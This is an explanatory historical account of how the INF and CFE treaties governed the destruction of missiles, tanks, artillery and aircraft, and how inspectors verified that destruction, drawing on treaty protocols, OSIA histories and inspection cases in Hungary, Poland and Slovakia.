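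The Soviet Union could put the remaining heavy truck, without the rear of its chassis, to civilian use. It also removed the loading gear and the same length of chassis from the transporter vehicles, which carried missiles but could not fire them. It destroyed the last of these launchers and transporters at Sarny on 28 May 1991.

The United States destroyed its launchers more thoroughly. In October 1988, at Hausen in West Germany, US Army engineers cut up nine Pershing II launchers with acetylene torches. Each had cost $830,000, and the Army planned to sell the pieces for scrap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Under INF Treaty Terms, Starts Dismantling Launchers in W. Germany*. The United States had itself proposed cutting its launcher chassis in half.

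According to the White House analysis, the Soviet procedure also left the vehicle inoperable as a launcher. That is correct, but the Soviet vehicle would have been easier to rebuild because its engine, axles and most of its frame survived. The total ban partly offset this, since a rebuilt launcher would have had no lawful missile to fire.

### Launching missiles to destroy them

Each side could also get rid of up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by firing them, without warheads, during the treaty's first six months. This option did not apply to shorter-range missiles.

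The difficulty was that the treaty also banned flight tests, and a launch for destruction looks much like a test. The Protocol therefore tried to make the launches useless to engineers:

- The owner could not transmit or recover any data from the missile, except unencrypted data needed for safety on the range.
- Missiles had to fly from designated sites to impact areas already in use for that type, with all their stages igniting.
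- At least six hours had to pass between launches.
- No missile could serve as a target for an interceptor.

Just before each launch, an inspector confirmed the type of missile by sight. The six-hour gap between launches was presumably meant to stop crews from practising a salvo, in which many missiles are fired together, as in war. It did little to limit the total, since 100 launches would fit into 25 days.

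The Soviet Union destroyed 72 of its SS-20s, about one in nine, by launching them from Chita and Kansk in Siberia. The United States launched none of its missiles because of the cost and complexity. A Soviet officer insisted to Lajoie that launching was the "natural" death of a missile.

Despite the rules, inspectors could see whether the missiles worked. According to Lajoie, all 72 SS-20s launched on time, and the crews never needed their standby spares. If those missiles were typical of the force, 72 consecutive successful launches imply, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 4 percent of SS-20s would have failed to launch. Learning this would normally require paying for a long series of tests. But the knowledge had little military value, because the Soviet Union had to give up every remaining SS-20 by 1991.

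### Display and accidental loss

Each state could keep up to 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers for static display, for example in museums. Training items counted toward the same limits. The owner had to remove the missile's propellant and disable the launcher's erector, and the other side could inspect the items within 60 days of being told where they were.

Display was the least permanent method in the Protocol because it required no cutting or crushing. To cheat, a state would have had to refuel the missiles, which is difficult with solid fuel, and reinstall guidance and warheads. Fifteen restored SS-20s could have carried 45 warheads. The risk was small because few missiles could be displayed and their locations were known, which would have made it hard to hide a missile's disappearance from a museum.

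The Protocol also covered missiles and launchers lost or destroyed by accident. The owner had 48 hours to report the type, the circumstances and the "approximate or assumed location", and the other side could then inspect the accident site.

This rule was more open to abuse. An item reported as lost counted as eliminated even if nobody found the wreckage, and the Protocol did not limit how many losses a state could report. A state could in theory have hidden a missile and reported that it had sunk in a lake. One such report might have been accepted, but several would have aroused suspicion, and the other side could have sent inspectors to each site.

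### Warheads and guidance

The treaty did not require either side to destroy any nuclear warheads. Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove and keep the "nuclear warhead device" and the guidance elements, but still had to destroy the structure around them. For the SS-20, this included the re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere.

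West Germany owned Pershing IA missiles, while the United States held their warheads. The treaty did not cover these missiles, but West Germany promised to dismantle them once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated theirs. The Protocol therefore set the deadline for American and Soviet missiles 15 days before the end of the three years. In those last 15 days, the United States was to bring home the re-entry vehicles for the German missiles and destroy them, again after removing the nuclear devices.

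The White House analysis gives three reasons for not destroying the warheads. Destroying them would achieve nothing unless the treaty also banned the production of new ones, and such a ban would be extremely hard to verify because warheads are small. The United States also wanted to keep the nuclear material inside them. The first reason also applied to guidance equipment. Officials who testified in the Senate added that they wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from secret warhead technology, according to Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle*.

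Critics on both the left and the right attacked the exemption. Farenthold, who considered the treaty a modest first step, objected that the warheads would be kept intact. The conservative senator Jesse Helms complained that the treaty spared "the part of the nuclear weapon that kills people and destroys property" and warned that the warheads might be aimed at the United States again. *Time* regarded this as a tactic to delay a popular treaty, since Helms was not known for supporting disarmament.

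Helms was right that the warheads could be used again. The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's warheads as air-dropped B61-10 bombs and sent them back to Europe, according to Brookings' *Pershing II Missile Test Launch*. The warheads of the American cruise missiles, about 400 in all, stayed in storage until the United States retired them in 2006–07, according to Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. When workers later began taking them apart, officials were still considering whether to reuse the components.

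The treaty still removed a fast means of delivering nuclear weapons. A Pershing II could reach important Soviet targets within minutes of launch, whereas a bomb has to travel by aircraft, which are slower and can be shot down by air defences. The treaty left the size of the nuclear stockpiles to each government. Richter notes that it contained no provisions for counting warheads or verifying their dismantlement, so neither side could use it to find out what had happened to the other's warheads.

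## How tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery were destroyed under the CFE Treaty

The INF Treaty had a procedure for each of ten types of missile. The CFE Treaty covered 21 types of tank alone, owned by armies with very different workshops, so it set rules for whole classes of weapon and offered a choice of methods. The rules are in the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (Federation of American Scientists, 1990), usually called the Protocol on Reduction. It specified what damage was required and let each state inflict it by "any technological means it deems appropriate". A state could also pick a different method for each tank.

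Owners could choose how to destroy their equipment as long as the wreck met the treaty's standard. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, gives the example of a crew choosing between TNT and plastic explosive. NATO had settled on this principle before it had any measurements. Its April 1990 draft, reproduced in Houser (1990), *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, already left the technology to the owner but marked the procedure for cutting up a tank "to be developed".

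### The parts that had to arrive together

For a tank, the owner had to present the hull, the turret and the main gun, including the gun's tube, breech (the mechanism that closes the rear end), trunnions (the pins on which it tilts) and trunnion mounts. The owner had to present the same parts of an armoured combat vehicle, if it had a turret and gun. For a towed gun, the required parts were the tube, breech, cradle and trails (the legs that brace it against the ground). For a self-propelled gun, the owner also had to present the hull and any turret. A mortar's required parts were its tube and base plate, and a rocket launcher's were its tubes or rails and their bases. For aircraft and helicopters, the fuselage was enough.

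Under the complete-assembly rule, these parts had to arrive joined together. According to the US commentary, the rest of the vehicle could be missing, including a tank's engine, tracks or radios. GAO's *Nations' Treaty Compliance and U.S. Cost Control* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that a state had to show each turret with its own hull and gun, rather than heap its turrets in one pile. Polish and Czech crews nevertheless presented some T-55 tanks in pieces, which led to disputes with American inspectors.

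### Four ways to destroy a tank

The drafters wanted to take away a tank's firepower, mobility and armour protection. The Protocol offered four methods:

| Method | Gun | Turret | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severing | Weld or cut the breech; cut the tube within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut one trunnion and its mount | Cut two sectors of at least 60 degrees from the turret opening; cut out both final drive openings |
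| Deformation | Treat the breech and tube as in severing; cut one trunnion | Reduce the width by at least 20 percent | Reduce the width by at least 20 percent |
| Smashing | Visibly crack or bend the tube; visibly deform the breech ring | Crack it in at least one place; wreck one trunnion and its mount | Crack it in at least three places |
| Explosive demolition | Split the tube; tear off, fuse or deform the breech block; rupture the gun mount | Crack and distort it | Crack and distort it; destroy the mounting of at least one road wheel |

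The Protocol let owners choose their means of destruction, but for explosive demolition it also specified where to put the charges. The crew had to open the hatches, place one charge in the gun tube, one in the turret beside the gun mounting, and one each on the inside and outside of the same side of the hull, then fire all four at once. The charge outside the hull had to avoid "natural weaknesses such as welds or escape hatches". This rule resembles the INF requirement to cut away from the joints, since a blast at a weld might only open a seam that a workshop could close again.

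Inspectors could check severing and deformation with a tape measure. Smashing left more to judgement, since the Protocol gave no minimum length for a crack. The smashing rules also did not mention the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks, so a smashed tank could in theory have kept the parts it needed to move. This probably mattered little, because a wrecking ball that can crack tank armour does a lot of other damage. The general rule against restoring equipment for military use also applied to smashed tanks.

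### A T-55 cut up by severing

The T-55 is a Soviet tank from the 1950s that weighs about 36 tonnes and has a 100-millimetre gun. To destroy one by severing, a crew first stripped the chassis of the equipment that served the weapons and lifted off the turret. The crew then made five sets of cuts or welds.

The crew first disabled the gun's breech, where a heavy steel block slides into the breech ring to seal the tube for firing. They could weld the block to the ring in at least two places, so that nobody could load the gun, or cut through one side of the ring, so that it could no longer hold the block against the pressure of firing.

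The crew then cut the gun tube in two, no more than 100 millimetres in front of the breech ring. A cut near the muzzle would have left a shorter gun that might still have worked. Gas pressure is very high close to the breech, so a tube welded back together there would probably burst. An army could fit a spare tube instead, but only if the breech was intact. The US commentary gives this as the reason for destroying both the tube and the breech of an artillery piece, and it applies equally to a tank gun.

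An army with a complete spare gun could have replaced the tube and breech together, so the third cut severed one trunnion and its mount in the turret. The trunnions carry the gun's weight and pass its recoil into the turret, so a new gun would have had no sound mounting on one side. To repair the mount, a workshop would have had to rebuild part of the turret's armour and align the two sides accurately enough for the gun to tilt and aim.

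A spare turret would have solved that problem too, so the fourth step damaged the rim of the hull opening, on which the turret turns. The crew cut two pieces from the rim, each spanning at least 60 degrees and measuring at least 200 millimetres outward from the edge, which together made up at least a third of the circle. On an opening 1.8 metres across, each piece would be at least about 94 centimetres long. A workshop could weld in new plate, but it would then have to machine the whole rim flat and round again before a turret of several tonnes could turn on it.

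Finally, the crew cut out the parts of the hull around both final drive openings, which on a T-55 are at the rear. Armies keep spare final drives, but each has to bolt into a precisely placed opening in thick armour, and this cut removed the openings. A repair crew would have had to make new sections of hull and align them with the gearbox.

By this stage the owner would have needed a new hull, turret and gun, which amounts to a new tank. Once in service, that tank would have counted against the ceiling.

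### What the owner could keep

The state could keep any part that the Protocol did not require it to damage. *Reductions* gives communication systems as an example. For a T-55, such parts included the engine, gearbox, tracks, road wheels, sights and radios. The state could also sell the debris.

Armies could use these parts to keep their remaining tanks running. A state that cut up 1,000 T-55s might therefore have ended up with fewer tanks but a better supply of engines. This was consistent with the treaty, which limited the number of tanks rather than their condition. It would have been a serious weakness only if engines had been the hardest part of a tank to obtain.

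One German firm dismantled over 14,000 armoured vehicles for scrap and spare parts, about half of them from the former East German army, according to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2011). BICC, a German disarmament research centre, reports that income from scrap and reused materials apparently covered the Czech Republic's costs and more than covered Spain's.

The wish to salvage parts also influenced which ones the negotiators listed for destruction. Several states insisted on keeping aircraft wings, so the Protocol required the destruction of only the fuselage. States could also keep a personnel carrier's machine guns, if they were under 20 millimetres, and the turret that held them. Slovakia could therefore have kept the turrets that were missing from the ten OT-62s at Trencin.

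### Carriers, guns and aircraft

The severing rules for the other classes concentrated on the parts that each weapon most needed:

| Weapon | What the owner had to sever | Other methods in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carrier | Both final drive openings, or both front-wheel gearbox mountings if it had wheels | Explosives, smashing |
| Infantry fighting vehicle or heavy armament combat vehicle | The same, plus the gun and turret opening as on a tank | Explosives, smashing |
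| Towed gun | Breech and tube as on a tank, left trunnion and its mounting, trails | Explosives |
| Self-propelled gun | Breech and tube as on a tank, left trunnion and its mount, both final drive openings | Explosives, smashing |
| Mortar | Tube, base plate, left trunnion, any breech | Explosives, bending |
| Rocket launcher | Tubes or rails and their bases, away from the joints | Explosives, bending |
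| Combat aircraft | Fuselage, into three parts | Crushing, use as a target drone |
| Attack helicopter | Tail boom and at least two transmission mounts | Explosives, crushing |

A personnel carrier had no main gun to destroy, so severing removed only its mobility, and the rest of the hull could stay whole. To demolish a carrier with explosives, the crew put a charge on the floor and secured the hatches, but they opened the hatches when demolishing a tank. The Protocol does not explain the difference, but the trapped pressure probably helped to split the carrier's thin sides and roof, as required.

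The Protocol required cutting the left trunnion on artillery but allowed cutting either one on tanks. Fixing the side prevents anyone from assembling a complete pair of trunnions from two wrecks, an advantage the US commentary does not mention. An owner who could cut the left trunnion of one gun and the right trunnion of the next would still have one intact trunnion for each side.

Aircraft needed fewer cuts. Crews severed the nose just in front of the cockpit and the tail in the central wing area. They could not cut along assembly joints, and any joints near the cuts had to be in the severed parts. They could instead crush the fuselage to reduce its height, width or length by at least 30 percent. On a helicopter, crews had to cut, fuse or deform at least two of the mounts for the transmission, which drives the rotor. If they used explosives, the blast had to cut the fuselage in two through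 the mounting area.

### Torches and a wrecking ball

Most states cut up their equipment with torches, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Torches were cheap and familiar to workers at any repair depot, and a straight cut was easy to measure. A photograph in the history shows American inspectors checking the length and position of a cut on a gun tube. The Independent's *A Farewell to 50,000 Arms* describes workers using oxyacetylene torches at Germersheim in Germany, where the US Army destroyed some of its own vehicles. It adds that explosives were often unsuitable because sites were near buildings or full of other equipment.

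Poland smashed much of its equipment with a steel ball. At its reduction sites, a magnet held the eight-ton ball at the top of a gantry and released it onto the vehicle in a chamber below, as photographs in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Reduction Process* show. The crew repeated the drop until the damage met the Protocol's standards. The main difficulty was the pad under the vehicle. Colonel Stanislaw Malinowski, who directed the Polish Verification Center, told the American historians that an ordinary pad would break after three or four drops, so Poland developed and patented a tougher material. Polish crews also said that the ball worked better when they took the tanks apart first, which was one reason for the dispute over complete assemblies.

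States did not use the Protocol's other two methods for destroying tanks, which were explosive demolition and crushing. NATO countries tested explosive demolition in the hope that it would be cheap, but the results were poor. Crushing gave satisfactory results if the crew first heated the metal until it softened, but this was too slow and expensive. The negotiators had offered four methods because they could not know in advance which would work at scale.

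### How the states loosened the rules

The severing rules were also expensive to follow. In December 1992, Germany, Russia and Belarus joined Ukraine in asking the JCG to approve cheaper procedures. In April 1993, Russia invited the other states to a base outside St Petersburg, where army warrant officers demonstrated a shorter set of cuts. They argued that disabling one final drive was enough to make a tank useless, and that the gun tube and turret opening needed only partial cuts. The other states accepted the proposal after discussions in Vienna, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cost of TLE Reductions*.

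The decision of the Joint Consultative Group (1993), dated 11 May, let states choose between the old cuts and new ones:

| Part of the tank | Rule of 1990 | Alternatives from May 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun tube | Cut through within 100 mm of the breech ring | Cut through within 200 mm, or cut a slot at least 150 mm long within 1,000 mm |
| Turret opening | Cut out two sectors | Cut out one sector, or cut away the hull deck from the front plate to the back of the opening |
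| Final drives | Cut out both openings | Cut out one opening, or cut the hull into at least three sections |

The new rules still required damage to the breech, tube, trunnion, turret opening and drive, so a spare gun or turret alone would not have restored the tank. A tank with one final drive can power only one track and cannot drive normally, but a workshop would have had about half as much hull to rebuild. The Russian demonstration addressed whether the tank still worked, which is easier to show than how long a repair would take.

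The same decision dropped the requirement to place explosive charges in fixed positions. Crews could place the charges as they liked, and blow up the hull, turret and gun separately, provided the wreck showed the required damage. Explosive demolition now followed the principle that the owner chose the means of destruction.

The rules for artillery changed more. The Joint Consultative Group (1994) decided on 24 May that a crew could cut a gun tube up to 2,000 millimetres from the breech ring instead of 100. Two metres of tube is enough for a short howitzer, so disabling the gun now depended on the damage to the breech and trunnion. One new option for the breech was only a groove 10 millimetres deep and 150 millimetres long in a rail of the breech block. These alternatives look weaker than those for tanks, because an army could replace a damaged breech block more easily than part of a hull.

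Other decisions added methods of destruction. The 1990 rules did not allow the use of a wrecking ball on towed guns and mortars. Poland proposed using its own, and the Joint Consultative Group (1994) permitted this in a decision of 8 March. The ball had to crack or bend the tube and deform the breech, the trunnion attachment and the trails.

Germany proposed a machine, nicknamed the "cheese slicer", that crushed and cut lightly armoured vehicles in one operation. The Joint Consultative Group (1993) decided on 29 June that the machine must leave no piece larger than 500 by 500 by 1,000 millimetres. Nobody could rebuild a vehicle from such pieces, but inspectors could not easily find its serial number among them. The states therefore gave up their right to record serial numbers after destruction, and inspectors gained the right to watch the machine continuously. Inspectors had to identify each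 vehicle before it was destroyed, as with the SS-20s blown up at Kapustin Yar.

### Display, targets, training and accidents

A state could also dispose of limited numbers of weapons without destroying them by the usual methods. The percentages below refer to the maximum number of weapons in each class that the state had said it would keep:

| Use | Weapons | Limit for each state | What the owner had to do |
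|---|---|---|---|
| Static display | All classes | 1 percent or 8 items, whichever was greater | Disable the fuel tanks, engine and gun |
| Ground targets | Tanks, armoured combat vehicles, self-propelled artillery | 2.5 percent of tanks and of armoured combat vehicles; 50 artillery pieces | Disable the breech, one trunnion and the drive |
| Ground instruction | Aircraft, helicopters | 5 percent | Cut the airframe or, for aircraft, remove and disable certain parts |
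| Target drones | Aircraft | 200 | Shoot them down and send evidence within 90 days |
| Accidents | All classes | 1.5 percent | Report within 7 days and send evidence within 90 |

The Soviet Union planned to keep 13,150 tanks and had to reduce its holdings by 7,575, according to figures in Koulik and Kokoski. Under these limits, it could have claimed at most 131 tanks for display, 328 as targets and 197 as accidental losses. Those 656 tanks were less than 9 percent of the required reduction, so it had to destroy nearly all its surplus tanks or convert them to civilian vehicles.

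The required damage depended on how the equipment would be used afterwards. A tank on display had to look intact, so the owner could leave the gun tube whole. The owner had to weld the gun so that it could not turn or tilt, and in some designs cut three teeth from the gearing on each side. The owner could fill the engine compartment with concrete, or remove the engine and transmission and damage their mounts. For a tank used as a target, the owner had to remove the final drive openings, since the tank did not need to move, but could leave the gun tube and turret opening uncut. One option for training aircraft left the engine in place and one fuel tank usable, presumably so that mechanics could practise running the engine. The owner had to remove the weapons and tail fin and damage the fin's mountings.

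Each state could also keep two working examples of every listed type in museums. This allowed at most 42 tanks, too few to matter when the ceilings were in the thousands.

The destruction of aircraft as target drones or in accidents was harder to verify because it did not happen at a reduction site. The negotiators could not agree on a right to watch aircraft being shot down, so for target drones they relied on written evidence and a cap of 200. This cap was fairly generous, given that the Soviet Union had to remove only 1,461 aircraft. According to the US commentary, a state did not have to supply photographs of accidents because many aircraft crash at sea. The INF Treaty had set no limit on accidental losses. The CFE Treaty capped them at 1.5 percent, a simple improvement that limited how much a state could gain from false reports even if nobody could disprove them.

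In July 1995, four months before the final deadline, the Joint Consultative Group (1995) also let states count derelict or combat-damaged equipment as destroyed. The damage had to be irreversible and as severe as an approved procedure would have caused. Inspectors had to decide, for example, whether a tank's turret could still turn and whether its hull could still hold a final drive. If the item did not qualify, the state could damage it further while the inspectors were there.

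This decision relaxed the complete-assembly rule by letting a state lay out a wreck's main parts together if it could not present the wreck in one piece. That made it possible again to pass off scrap as a recently owned tank, so the JCG limited each state's use of the exception to 300 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces and 45 aircraft and helicopters, or to 2 percent of its combined maximum levels if that was greater.

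## What inspectors checked, recorded and signed

The rules on cutting and crushing were useful only if the other side could tell whether crews had followed them. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to be present when the owner destroyed a missile or launcher at an elimination site. Under the CFE Treaty, inspectors had the right to record the equipment before the work began, watch the destruction, and check the wrecks afterwards.

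### An SS-20 at Kapustin Yar

In the summer of 1988, Lajoie led the American team that watched Soviet crews blow up the first SS-20s at Kapustin Yar. Moscow had given notice at least a month earlier. According to the treaty text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the owner had to announce each elimination 30 days ahead, or ten days ahead if it planned to launch the missiles. The notice gave the number and type of items, the site, the starting date and the airport where inspectors should arrive. For intermediate-range missiles, it also named the place they had come from.

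The United States then had to give 72 hours' notice of its team's arrival, with the inspectors' names. Teams checking a base's inventory gave only 16 hours' notice and did not name the base until after they had landed. Elimination inspections did not need surprise, because the host had chosen the date and could not start without the inspectors. The treaty also obliged each side to send inspectors, which protected the owner from a rival that might delay the schedule by staying away.

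An elimination team could have up to 20 members, twice the usual limit, and at least two had to speak the host's language. The INF inspection rules on the Federation of American Scientists site let the team bring measuring tapes, scales, radiation detectors and cameras. Only an escort could take pictures, at the inspectors' request, using the team's instant camera, which produced a print for each side. Whenever an inspector recorded a measurement, one person from each side signed the record on the spot.

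The hosts gave the team a schedule of the work, and the inspectors compared the missiles with the notice. Immediately before the destruction began, an inspector had to confirm and record the type and number of items. The team could also look inside the launch canisters if it thought this necessary. Lajoie reflected that four years earlier, when he was a military attaché in Moscow, being caught within 100 miles of the inspection site at Kapustin Yar would have put him in serious difficulty.

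The inspectors compared their measurements with the figures the two states had exchanged when they signed the treaty. The first stage of a Pershing IA, for example, was listed as 2.83 metres long, 1.02 metres across and 2.45 tonnes in weight. A photograph in the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site shows a Soviet inspector at Longhorn reading the scales before a Pershing II was destroyed. The history gives no reason for the weighing, but weight is a good test for a solid-fuel stage because an empty motor case with the right dimensions would still be much too light.

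Once the inspectors had certified the missile, they moved back to a safe distance and watched the explosion. They then had to return to the site to make sure that nothing was left, although Lajoie says the results were "clearly unambiguous" from a distance. If a crew departed from the agreed procedure, the inspectors could point this out to their escorts and refuse to sign, but they could not stop the work. Lajoie says his teams signed only when they were completely satisfied. The treaty does not set out what would have followed a refusal, though the dispute would presumably have gone to the Special Verification Commission.

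A representative of each side confirmed in writing that the procedure was complete and how many items of each type it had covered. The team leader had two hours from the end of the inspection to hand over a factual report in English and Russian, with any photographs attached. The hosts could add written comments. The team leader and an escort signed the report, and each side kept a copy. Within 48 hours of the destruction, the owner had to notify the other side of the change in its holdings.

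These documents did not have to include serial numbers. Under a total ban, it made no difference which SS-20 a crew destroyed on a given day, because the Soviet Union had to destroy all of them. The inspectors also kept the missile in view between the identity check and the explosion, so they did not need a number to confirm it was the same missile.

Richter writes that the INF system was designed to assure the parties that every step of an elimination followed the rules, not only that it was completed. Checking every step took many people. According to the OSIA history's closing pages on the INF eliminations, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, the United States sent 129 elimination teams to the Soviet Union in three years and provided 64 escort teams for Soviet inspectors watching American eliminations. On average, each American elimination team witnessed the elimination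 of about 14 missiles, along with their launchers and other equipment. Most of the teams whose size the history gives had nine to twelve members, but the United States sent a full 20 to watch the elimination of the last SS-20s.

### Old tanks at Szabadszallas

On 17 March 1993, Lieutenant Colonel Edward Gallagher of OSIA led a team to Szabadszallas in Hungary for an "opening inspection", a CFE visit that records items before their reduction starts. Crews there were about to cut up 53 pieces of equipment.

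The CFE procedure also began with a notice, which went to all the other parties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, a copy of the treaty's inspection rules, required states to organise reductions into reporting periods of 30 to 90 days. At least 15 days before each period, the owner had to announce:

- the site, and the planned starting and finishing dates;
- the estimated number and type of items;
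- the units or depots they had come from;
- the method of destruction for each type;
- the time by which inspectors had to arrive if they wanted to see the equipment intact.

A state that wanted to inspect gave 96 hours' notice. The owner could not refuse, but did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site. A team could have up to nine members, including inspectors from other countries. Inspectors could use their own cameras and video recorders if they warned the escorts before taking pictures and asked permission inside most buildings.

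At an opening inspection, the team could copy the factory serial number from each item or put its own marks on the equipment. The owner kept a register at the site, which inspectors could read, listing each item's serial number and the dates its reduction began and ended. Gallagher's team recorded the serial numbers of all 53 items.

The inspectors could then stay and watch, or leave and come back. They could arrive at any time during the reporting period or the three days after it. At a "closing inspection", a team matched the numbers or marks on the wrecks with those recorded earlier and checked the damage against the Protocol on Reduction. The owner had to keep the listed parts available until the three days had passed, "unless inspection of those reduced elements has been completed earlier". This exception later caused trouble between NATO and the Eastern states.

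Before leaving, the team gave its escorts a report in a standard format, listing the site, the dates, the number and type of items, the serial numbers and the procedures the crew had used. The escorts had an hour to add comments and countersign. The escort leader's signature acknowledged only receipt of the report, whereas the INF Treaty required joint confirmation. Within seven days of the end of the period, the owner told all the parties what it had destroyed.

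During the opening inspection at Szabadszallas, inspectors found that 18 of the vehicles, all wartime T-34 tanks, had no breech blocks and so were not complete assemblies. The Hungarian escorts produced documents showing that workers at the Csepel Iron Works had destroyed 86 breech blocks on 19 July 1989, more than a year before the treaty was signed. Gallagher accepted this and wrote a comment in his report instead of declaring an ambiguity, according to the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

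The documents were Hungary's own, and they could not prove that the missing breech blocks had come from these tanks. Gallagher's decision was still sensible, because a hidden breech block for a 50-year-old gun would have been worth very little, and the crews were going to cut up the guns and hulls anyway.

### Watching everything or checking before and after

The two procedures differed at almost every step:

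| Step | INF elimination | CFE reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's notice | 30 days, to the other side | 15 days, to all parties |
| Inspectors' notice | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Largest team | 20 | 9 |
| Presence during destruction | Required | Optional |
| How inspectors identified an item | Type, size and, if needed, weight | Type, and serial number or inspectors' mark |
| Who took photographs | The hosts, on request | The inspectors |
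| Owner's notice of completion | Within 48 hours | Within 7 days |

Full witnessing gives stronger assurance because it leaves the owner no time to swap one item for another. Under the CFE procedure, a dishonest state could in principle have shown inspectors 50 working tanks, driven them away and cut up 50 derelict ones instead. The derelict tanks would have needed the right serial numbers, but a state with a workshop could have restamped them. The inspectors' own marks were harder to fake because the state did not know in advance what they would look like or where they would be.

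Such a swap would still have been risky. The owner would have needed spare hulks of the same type and a way to move them in undetected by satellites or neighbours. Inspectors could also have arrived on any day during the exchange. A state with few derelict tanks had little to gain from a swap, so before-and-after checks were weakest where old equipment was plentiful, as in parts of the former Soviet Union.

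Watching a tank being cut did little to help inspectors judge the damage. A severed T-55 looks the same a week later, and an inspector can still measure the gap in the hull. The INF Treaty relied heavily on explosions and burning, which leave much less to examine, so its inspectors had to be present. The CFE states let inspectors watch Germany's "cheese slicer" continuously for the same reason.

Constant watching would also have required many inspectors. At Dabrowa Gornicza in Poland, a team watched crews smash 43 tanks in three days by dropping an eight-ton ball on them. At that rate, one team would have needed about 2,400 days to watch the destruction of all 34,665 items that the Eastern group had to reduce. Two teams could have finished in the 40 months allowed if the work had moved from one site to the next. But several countries were destroying equipment at the same time, and cutting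 with torches was probably slower. Watching everything would therefore have taken many more than two teams, and most of them would have spent much of their time waiting.

### Four ambiguities in 110 missions

When CFE inspectors had a factual doubt, both sides had to settle it during the visit if they could, and the escorts had to give explanations promptly. If the doubt remained, the inspectors recorded the question, the explanations and any photographs in their report as an ambiguity. An ambiguity carried no penalty and did not halt the destruction, but other governments could read about it and raise it in the Joint Consultative Group (JCG).

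American team leaders declared four ambiguities in 110 reduction missions:

| Date | Site | What the inspectors found | The owner's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Dabrowa Gornicza, Poland | 43 T-55 tanks in pieces | Dismantled tanks were easier to transport and to smash |
| September 1993 | Trencin, Slovakia | 6 of 50 OT-64 carriers without turrets | Workers had removed the turrets before the treaty was signed |
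| November 1993 | Trencin, Slovakia | 10 of 38 OT-62 carriers without turrets | Only the "A" model had a turret |
| March 1994 | Novy Jicin, Czech Republic | 15 T-55 tanks in pieces and 14 partly dismantled | All the parts were at the site |

The history does not explicitly call the September 1993 case an ambiguity, but it describes no other case that could be the fourth.

Gallagher also led the team at Dabrowa Gornicza, where he found the parts of the T-55s sorted into stacks. He objected that his inspectors could not tell whether the parts came from 43 tanks or from a store of spares. The team stayed from 26 to 29 October, recorded the components' serial numbers, and confirmed that the Poles had reduced all 43 tanks.

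Even constant watching could not fully answer Gallagher's objection, because his team saw 43 sets of parts destroyed but had not seen 43 assembled tanks. To confirm that Poland had 43 fewer tanks, inspectors would have had to check the unit that gave them up. The notice named that unit, so another team could have compared the unit's holdings with earlier declarations. Poland later began to present its tanks assembled, which suggests that an entry in a report could change a state's behaviour without a formal sanction.

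In November 1993, Gallagher's team at Trencin partly worked around the dispute over the OT-62s by confirming the destruction of three carriers, two of them without turrets, and leaving the rest for a later closing inspection. That way, the JCG could settle the dispute while the work continued.

All four ambiguities concerned the condition in which owners presented their equipment. None involved a cut in the wrong place or a wreck whose serial number failed to match. This is good evidence that the countries American teams visited destroyed the equipment they presented. It is weaker evidence about the treaty as a whole, because inspectors at a reduction site saw only what the owner had chosen to send there. The number of ambiguities also depended on team leaders' judgement. Gallagher recorded missing turrets as an ambiguity and missing breech blocks as a comment, although both broke the same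 rule on complete assemblies.

### Wrecks that another team had already confirmed

In early October 1993, Major Henry Storey led a multinational NATO team to Trencin for a closing inspection of 50 OT-64 carriers. When he arrived, he learned that a Hungarian team had confirmed the reduction of 44 of them on 28 September. The Slovaks had scrapped the wrecks, and Storey's team had no definite proof that the 44 carriers had been destroyed.

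These may have been the carriers that another American team had recorded at Trencin on 1 September, since 50 less the six without turrets is 44. This is uncertain because the Czechs and Slovaks shared the site, and the history describes the escorts at the first inspection as Czech but attributes the reductions at the second to the Slovaks.

NATO teams had met the same problem several times before. It arose because the CFE Treaty had been written for two opposing alliances, one of which no longer existed. NATO governments regarded it as a basic principle that each group would be able to confirm all of the other's reductions. By 1993, however, some Eastern states were as interested in their neighbours' armies as in NATO's.

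The treaty limited a state to five inspections a year of ordinary military sites and undeclared areas in any one country of its own group, but it set no such limit for reduction sites. The exception in the three-day rule seems to have let the owner dispose of the wrecks as soon as a team had completed a closing inspection. The rule did not require the team to come from the other group.

NATO had reason to object, because former allies might have overlooked each other's shortcuts and a NATO government could not check a wreck that had been melted down. But a neighbour that feared Slovakia's army had a stronger motive to look carefully than a distant NATO member did. The main loss was that NATO could not see the Hungarian evidence. If both sides had pooled their serial numbers, Storey could have compared the Hungarian list with an earlier NATO one and established which vehicles the Hungarians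 had seen cut up.

Storey's team should at least have been told about the Hungarian visit before reaching the site, because an owner that received a notice of inspection had to send copies to every other party immediately. The history does not explain why it was not.

### Mixed teams and a shared database

NATO's Verification Coordinating Committee had already tried to deal with these East-on-East inspections. In January 1993, it invited all the CFE states to a meeting and offered the Eastern states places on NATO teams if they stopped leading inspections within their own group. The Eastern states could also request particular inspections. Joining a NATO team let an Eastern government see a neighbour's forces without paying to lead a team itself. NATO also agreed to share the reduction data in VERITY, its inspection database.

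The first mixed team under this plan visited a Romanian base on 16 March 1993, according to another page of the OSIA history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Italy led the team, which included inspectors from Poland, Hungary and Azerbaijan. Six weeks later, a Czech officer joined an American team in Hungary. In November, a Hungarian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Gabor Nagy, served on an American team at Trencin, less than two months after other Hungarians had reached the OT-64s first.

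The offer made separate inspections less attractive but did not end them, so NATO members began sending inspectors to join Eastern teams. The United States did not take part at first because it feared doing so would encourage more East-on-East inspections. It changed its policy in May 1994, when American officers joined a Bulgarian-led team in Romania and a Polish-led team inspecting Ukrainian forces. In September, two Russian colonels served on an American team that inspected a Romanian battalion at Oradea.

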